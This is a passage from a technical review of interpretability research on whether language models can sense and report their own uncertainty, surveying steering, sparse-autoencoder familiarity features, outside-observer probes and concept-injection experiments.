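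Responding to a tag is different from monitoring an internal state. Monitoring requires a path from the model's internal state to its report, and Theron's insertions bypass that path. They test only whether the written report affects later behaviour. A model could learn to respond to such reports from ordinary text, where expressions of doubt often come before corrections.

Suppose an edit to attention heads makes a model write "10%" instead of "95%", and the model then rechecks its work. The edit may have changed only the number, which then led the model to recheck, as in these experiments. To rule this out, researchers could keep the written confidence the same with and without the edit, or measure a decision the model makes before it reports any confidence.

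Some evidence suggests that models notice errors that their percentages do not reflect. With a tag of 95% and the extra rule, Llama rechecked its work in 49.1% of continuations from a wrong step. For sound steps with the same tag, Theron reports a rate of at most 4.5%. Llama may have noticed something wrong, perhaps because the error led to an impossible result a few steps later. In Fleming and Daw's models, that would be postdecisional evidence, and Llama would not have needed to evaluate the step at the time of the error. Theron did not analyse token entropy or token probabilities, so his results do not show whether either changed at the wrong step.

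### Steering along the ambiguity direction

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) changed the activations directly instead of the text. They divided uncertainty into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each, they collected words that express it and words that express the corresponding certainty.

They then looked for the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to each word. They used the J-lens, a method from Gurnee et al. (2026) that estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens. If $\bar{J}$ is this average effect, the direction for word *a* is

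$$g_a = (W_U \, \text{diag}(\gamma) \, \bar{J})^{\top} e_a$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $\gamma$ holds the scaling factors of the final normalization, and $e_a$ selects the word from the vocabulary. Moving the activations along $g_a$ should, on average, raise that word's logit now or later. Each category's direction is the average for its uncertainty words minus the average for its certainty words, adjusted so that the four directions are at right angles to each other. To read a category from an activation, the researchers measure how far the activation points along that category's direction. The method doesn't require answers marked right or wrong.

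These readings contain some information about correctness. Braun and colleagues combined the four readings at the end of a model's reasoning into one score and multiplied it by the average token entropy. Among answers of similar length, the product predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 in three models, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for entropy alone and 0.66 to 0.68 for the readings alone. The improvement over entropy was consistent but modest in two of the models. Braun and colleagues call the readings a second-order signal, by which they mean only that the model can put the uncertainty into words, not that it evaluates its answer separately.

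The steering experiments used only Qwen3.5-27B. In one, the researchers added the ambiguity direction to the activations at 50 consecutive tokens of the model's reasoning, in 23 of its 64 layers. The reasoning before those tokens was identical with and without steering. The steered passage became less confident, and its text could then influence later reasoning. In other examples, the researchers steered only the question, and the model responded hesitantly to simple questions.

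These results consist of sample texts and do not include token entropy or accuracy for the steered runs, so it is unclear whether steering also flattened the token distribution, or whether the model hesitated more over wrong answers than right ones.

The effect may have a simpler explanation, because the direction was built to make words such as "ambiguous" more likely. Those words, once written, could disrupt later reasoning just as Theron's tags did. A useful control would copy the text from the steered passage into an unsteered run. The words alone would explain the effect if the later reasoning matched that of the steered run, but if it differed, the steered activations must also have had an influence.

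### Caution and knowledge of particular errors

Suppose one edit made a model decline more questions, recheck more steps and use more hesitant wording. If researchers had ruled out the influence of the written words, this would be good evidence that the edit did more than control a single output position, because a head that only raised the logit for "5" or "low" would not affect all three behaviors.

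However, the edit could still make the model more cautious in general, without the model having any estimate of whether a particular answer is right. The caution might depend on the tone of the prompt, or on whether the model recognizes a name in the question, which the next section considers.

To separate caution from an estimate of correctness, researchers need to look at individual questions. They would record which questions the unedited model gets wrong when it has to answer, then apply the edit, offer the option to decline, and check whether the model declines more of those questions. An edit that makes the model decline more often overall will usually make it decline more of the questions it would get wrong. The edited model should therefore be compared with the unedited model after adding a constant to the logit for declining, chosen so that both decline equally often.

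In an invented example, the unedited model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and in each case the model declines 30.

| Method | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Share of wrong answers withheld minus share of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining at random | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 0 |
| Constant added to the logit for declining | 15 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 12.5 points |
| Edit that strengthens an estimate of correctness | 8 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 41.7 points |

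The constant does better than random declining because it affects the questions with the smallest margins first, and the model is more often wrong on those. An edit therefore has to beat the constant, not just random declining, to provide evidence that it acts on an estimate of correctness.

The published results for Gemma allow a rough version of the first part of this calculation. As steering moved from the strongest high-confidence setting to the strongest low-confidence setting, the share of questions Gemma answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. If steering did not change the answers, Gemma withheld about 68% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. Withholding the same number at random would have withheld only about two fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Kumaran and colleagues do not compare steering with a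 constant push on "5", which might have done equally well.

Even a true estimate of correctness could fail this test if the edit shifted it equally on every question. Lowering every estimate by 0.2 has the same effect as raising the threshold for answering by 0.2, so the model would decline the same questions either way. The test is more informative for edits that remove a signal or change its strength, as ablation and head gating do. If certain heads carry an estimate that the model uses to decide whether to answer, removing them should make it worse at declining the questions it would get wrong, even if it declines the same share overall. Amplifying them may make it better.

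The edit must also be the same for every question, unlike the probe-controlled edit in the Qwen experiment. The questions should include some whose difficulty is misleading, so that a head responding only to difficulty fails the test.

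## Explanations that need no self-model, tested against outside observers

Even if removing a few attention heads makes a model worse at declining the questions it would get wrong, those heads may have responded only to cues in the question, such as its difficulty, the familiarity of its names or the rarity of its words.

The cues differ in how much they depend on the particular model. Anyone with a large collection of text can measure how rare a word is, and questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. Familiarity depends on what a particular model has learned, so it is the most plausible of the three as a kind of self-knowledge.

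### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity signals in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

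Each number in $a(x)$ is the strength of one feature. JumpReLU sets it to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so only a few features are active at any token. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, which can also be used for steering.

The researchers had the models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four types were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

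These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented a date of birth for Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, a far larger change than in the Gemma experiments on stated confidence. When the researchers instead changed the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined far fewer questions, which is better evidence that the unedited model uses this signal.

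The same features also control attention heads. To complete a statement about a film, Gemma first gathers the film's name at the name's last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 and L20H3, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. Removing such a head would probably make the model lose some facts and become less sure of its answers. Someone who measured only confidence could therefore mistake this attribute-copying head for a confidence head.

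Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each entity. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits in the expected direction, but only slightly.

They suggest that these features might be a form of self-knowledge, though perhaps one specific to recalling facts. This is reasonable because the labels came from the model's own answers, and the signal influences refusal, retrieval and, to a small extent, the model's reports about its knowledge. By contrast, the head imagined earlier only flattened the output distribution after a rare name.

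However, the signal appears too early to evaluate an answer. The researchers found the features with statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". At the last token of the title, Gemma has not yet processed "was directed by". The feature can therefore reflect whether Gemma tends to recall facts about the film, but not whether it will name the right director.

A model's familiarity with a name also doesn't always predict whether it will retrieve a fact correctly. It might recognize a famous player and still get his birthplace wrong, or know a single fact about an obscure one. The researchers counted an entity as known even if the model got two attributes right and several wrong, and they discarded entities with only one correct attribute. Comparing right and wrong answers about the same name would show whether the model has a signal beyond familiarity.

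A second feature comes closer to representing uncertainty about a particular question. In the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, the researchers searched for features whose strength at the end of the prompt, after the model had read the whole question, differed between right and wrong answers. They excluded refusals. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in news text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It seems to represent something being unknown, whether to the model or to anyone else. Many of the wrong answers probably concerned unfamiliar names, so this feature may partly duplicate the familiarity signal.

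### Predicting one model's errors from another model

If a signal comes only from the question, a second model that reads the same question should have it too. The outside-observer test therefore trains one probe on a model's own activations and others on the activations of different models, all to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. Only the difference in favour of its own activations counts as privileged:

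$$\text{surplus} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best observer}}$$

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model was both a target and an observer of the other two. The observers also included an embedding model, which turns text into vectors without answering questions. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). All the probes used activations at the last token of the question, before any answer.

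On the full test sets, the observers did about as well as the model's own probe. Gemma was the main exception on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors. Its advantage therefore seems to come from representing the questions better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models could hide a model's real advantage over outside observers in predicting its own correctness. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right and are both right or both wrong on 80%. If one knew perfectly when it would itself be right, but nothing specific about the other, it could use that self-knowledge to predict the other's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79.

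To remove this substitute, the researchers tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn when the observer would be right and reverse the prediction. The table shows the surplus on these questions, averaged over layers, from a version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

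| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

A model's own probe predicts its errors slightly better than outside observers do on factual questions, but not on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the observers usually did better than the model's own probe, though each pair of the original three models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. The advantage on factual questions cannot be explained by one model having better representations in general, because every model had an advantage in predicting its own errors on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

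The surplus is easy to overestimate, because even the models' own probes predict poorly on disagreements. The paper also gives each surplus as a share of the distance between the best observer and a perfect score, so the AUROC values can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the observer's AUROC was about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe about 0.53. For Llama, the two values were about 0.49 and 0.50. Across the factual datasets, the models' own probes reached only about 0.49 to 0.57 on disagreements, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on all questions. Results that the text describes as coming from the best layer show surpluses of up to 0.081, but even there the models' own probes reached only about 0.53 to 0.61.

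Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the observer at a disadvantage. On these questions the observer is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any signal of the observer's own success predicts the target's failure and can push the observer's AUROC below 0.5. Part of the surplus therefore comes from this drop in the observer's score. The reversal still requires some model-specific information, because it would not occur if the probes read only shared cues. But the surplus does not measure how well a model can predict its own mistakes.

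The surplus is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliably positive about 25 to 40% of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving what it has stored about the subject. Model-specific familiarity would also fit, since Ferrando's team found their best features in the middle layers. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions and on MATH. Familiar concepts therefore explain much of the prediction overall, but this test doesn't show whether they explain the surplus. Ashuach and colleagues also cite Chi et al. (2025), who found that a model's internal states looked the same when it retrieved a wrong fact as when it retrieved the right one. A familiarity signal would also look the same in both cases.

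The lack of a surplus in mathematics applies only to the end of the question, before the model has taken the steps that the outcome depends on. A probe after the answer, like the one in the Qwen head experiment, could detect a mistake made during those steps. Comparing that probe with one trained on another model reading the same worked solution would show how much of its information was specific to Qwen.

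### Reports that the input can explain

The observer in these tests can also be much simpler than another language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined two claims of introspection using probes given only the input embeddings, the numerical codes for tokens before the first layer.

The first claim, from Ji-An et al. (2025), is that a model can monitor its own activations. They gave a model sentences about everyday moral behaviour, each labelled by how the model's activations projected onto a particular direction, and the model then succeeded at labelling new sentences. But one direction came from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could also succeed by judging the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues trained that probe on shuffled labels, which left the direction without a clear meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common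 label. For the directions that captured the most variation in the activations, probes on the input embeddings matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

The second claim, from Steinmetz Yalon et al. (2026), is closer to uncertainty. It concerns conflicts between a fact a model has learned and a false statement in its prompt, such as "Paris" against "Rome" as the capital of France. The models had to report, in three categories, how strongly their activations favoured one of the two answers. When reporting the strength of the false answer, Llama-3-70B was right 54% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 42%. Probes given only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer (here "France" and "Rome") were right 55% and 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes used something like how common each name is, since models recall facts about common entities more reliably.

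The probes trained on far more than the 30 examples that each model saw in its prompt. Their success therefore shows that the task can be done from the names alone, but not that the models did it that way. The original study also injected a vector for the false answer and found that the models' reports shifted as expected. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection may have changed the names' representations, from which the models computed their reports. The same objection applies to edits of a head that responds to rare names.

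### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's concept injection experiments give better evidence that models can report something no reader of the text could know. He told models that researchers might insert a thought into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He made the injected vector for each of 50 random words by taking the model's activations after "Tell me about" and the word, then subtracting the average for other words. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. About 20% of the time, each model noticed the injection before the concept had appeared in its output, and named the concept. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

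The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so an observer who read it could only guess whether there had been one. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

It is less clear what the model detects. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not changed. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced the original pattern, often described these trials as injections too. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original result and also failed this harder test. The reports could therefore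 come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The researchers could not run the same test on the Claude models, so their results do not show what those models detected.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection mechanism, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and together suppress later features that make the model say "no" by default. Returning those later features to their normal activity during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

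Individual attention heads contributed almost nothing. The researchers took the 50 heads that seemed most relevant and trained probes on the residual stream before and after each head added its output. Adding the head's output lowered the probes' accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. Ablating whole attention layers also had little effect on detection, but ablating the MLP in layer 45 reduced it from 39.0% to 24.2%. If a model monitored its own errors in a similar way, editing heads one at a time could miss the mechanism.

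The same study shows how much an edit can change a model's reports by altering only its readiness to make them. The researchers suspected that refusal training had also taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction that makes it refuse harmful requests. The table compares the results with those for the base model.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injections detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
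|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | – | 42.3% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The base model reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one. The edited model detected far more injections than the instruction-tuned original. The edit may have improved the model's access to its own activations, but a lower threshold for saying "yes" would explain the figures just as well. If the model's evidence of an injection is normally distributed, with the same spread in trials with and without an injection, the edited model's rates put the two averages 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same separation and a threshold high enough to report only 10.8% of injections, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.1%, and a small set of control trials would almost always show no false alarms.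 The edit may therefore have revealed information that the model already had. The paper similarly describes the ability as underelicited.

None of these experiments concerns the chance that a model's answer is wrong. A model might detect an inserted pattern for "bread" and still fail to detect that it has named the wrong capital city. In one result, the average difference between the concepts Gemma detected and those it missed was a direction associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. But this direction reflects which inserted concepts were easy to detect, and the study did not test whether it predicts mistakes.

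### Control of activations and reports of preferences

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control an internal signal that an observer cannot identify. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without revealing that the score came from a probe on its activations. Each probe measured the sentence's sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. If the model can control the signal, the probe's output should end up higher when the score rewards high outputs than when it rewards low ones.

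The difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 tests, but always small. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment dataset, where high scores may make a conversation read more positively. If the probe already rated a sentence as positive, the version that rewarded positive activations would show high scores and the other would show low ones. Those scores could then push the activations apart without any deliberate control. Even the truth probe measured whether a given statement was true, not whether the model's own answer was likely to be right.

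Atkinson and colleagues trained preferences into a model and studied its reports of them. They drew the preferences at random, so an observer could not use common sense to guess, for example, how much a character cared about the noise of a washing machine. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its preferences.

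The difference seems to depend partly on where the model stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later, more accurate version relied on changes five or six layers earlier than the first version did. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the layers that produce reports to use it.

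A signal about errors that emerges near the top of the network while the model writes its answer may come too late for much of the processing behind the confidence report, for the same reason that Gemma's newline could not copy the finished answer probabilities. A probe could then find information about errors that the model does not report, but the preference experiments did not test this possibility.

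### An observer test for edited heads

Ren, Li, Zhao and their colleagues measured how their head edits changed a model's confidence, but they did not compare that confidence with an outside observer's predictions. A suitable comparison would use an edit that changes how often the model is right and test whether the model's reports change accordingly.

Researchers could switch the edit on in a random half of the trials and, before the model writes anything, ask it how likely it is to answer correctly. The text up to that point would then be identical in both conditions. The edit should be on while the model reads the question and later while it answers, but off while it states its confidence, when it could change the confidence words directly.

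The best observer would be an unedited copy of the same model, trained on examples of the edited model's right and wrong answers. It could learn which questions the edit tends to make the model get wrong, but it would have no information about whether the edit was on in a given trial. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without the edit and 30% of the time with it, and the edit is on in half the trials, the observer can do no better than predict 60% every time, for an expected Brier score of 0.24. The model would score 0.15 if its stated confidence matched its actual accuracy in each condition.

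Heads that retrieve facts, such as L18H5 and L20H3 in Gemma 2 2B, would be good targets for the edit. They read from the name's last token and write at the end of the prompt, so weakening them there would leave the familiarity signal at the name unchanged. If the model still reported high confidence while its accuracy fell, its confidence probably came from recognizing the name. If its confidence fell on the questions that the edit made it answer wrongly, that confidence would depend on something closer to retrieval. A larger model would suit this test better, because Gemma 2 2B tends to say that it knows even invented names.

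The experiment would also need harmless edits, which disturb the activations as much as the damaging edits do but leave accuracy unchanged. The injection experiments suggest that a model may respond to almost any irregularity. If its confidence fell as far after a harmless edit as after a damaging one, the drop would reflect the disturbance rather than a lower chance of being right.
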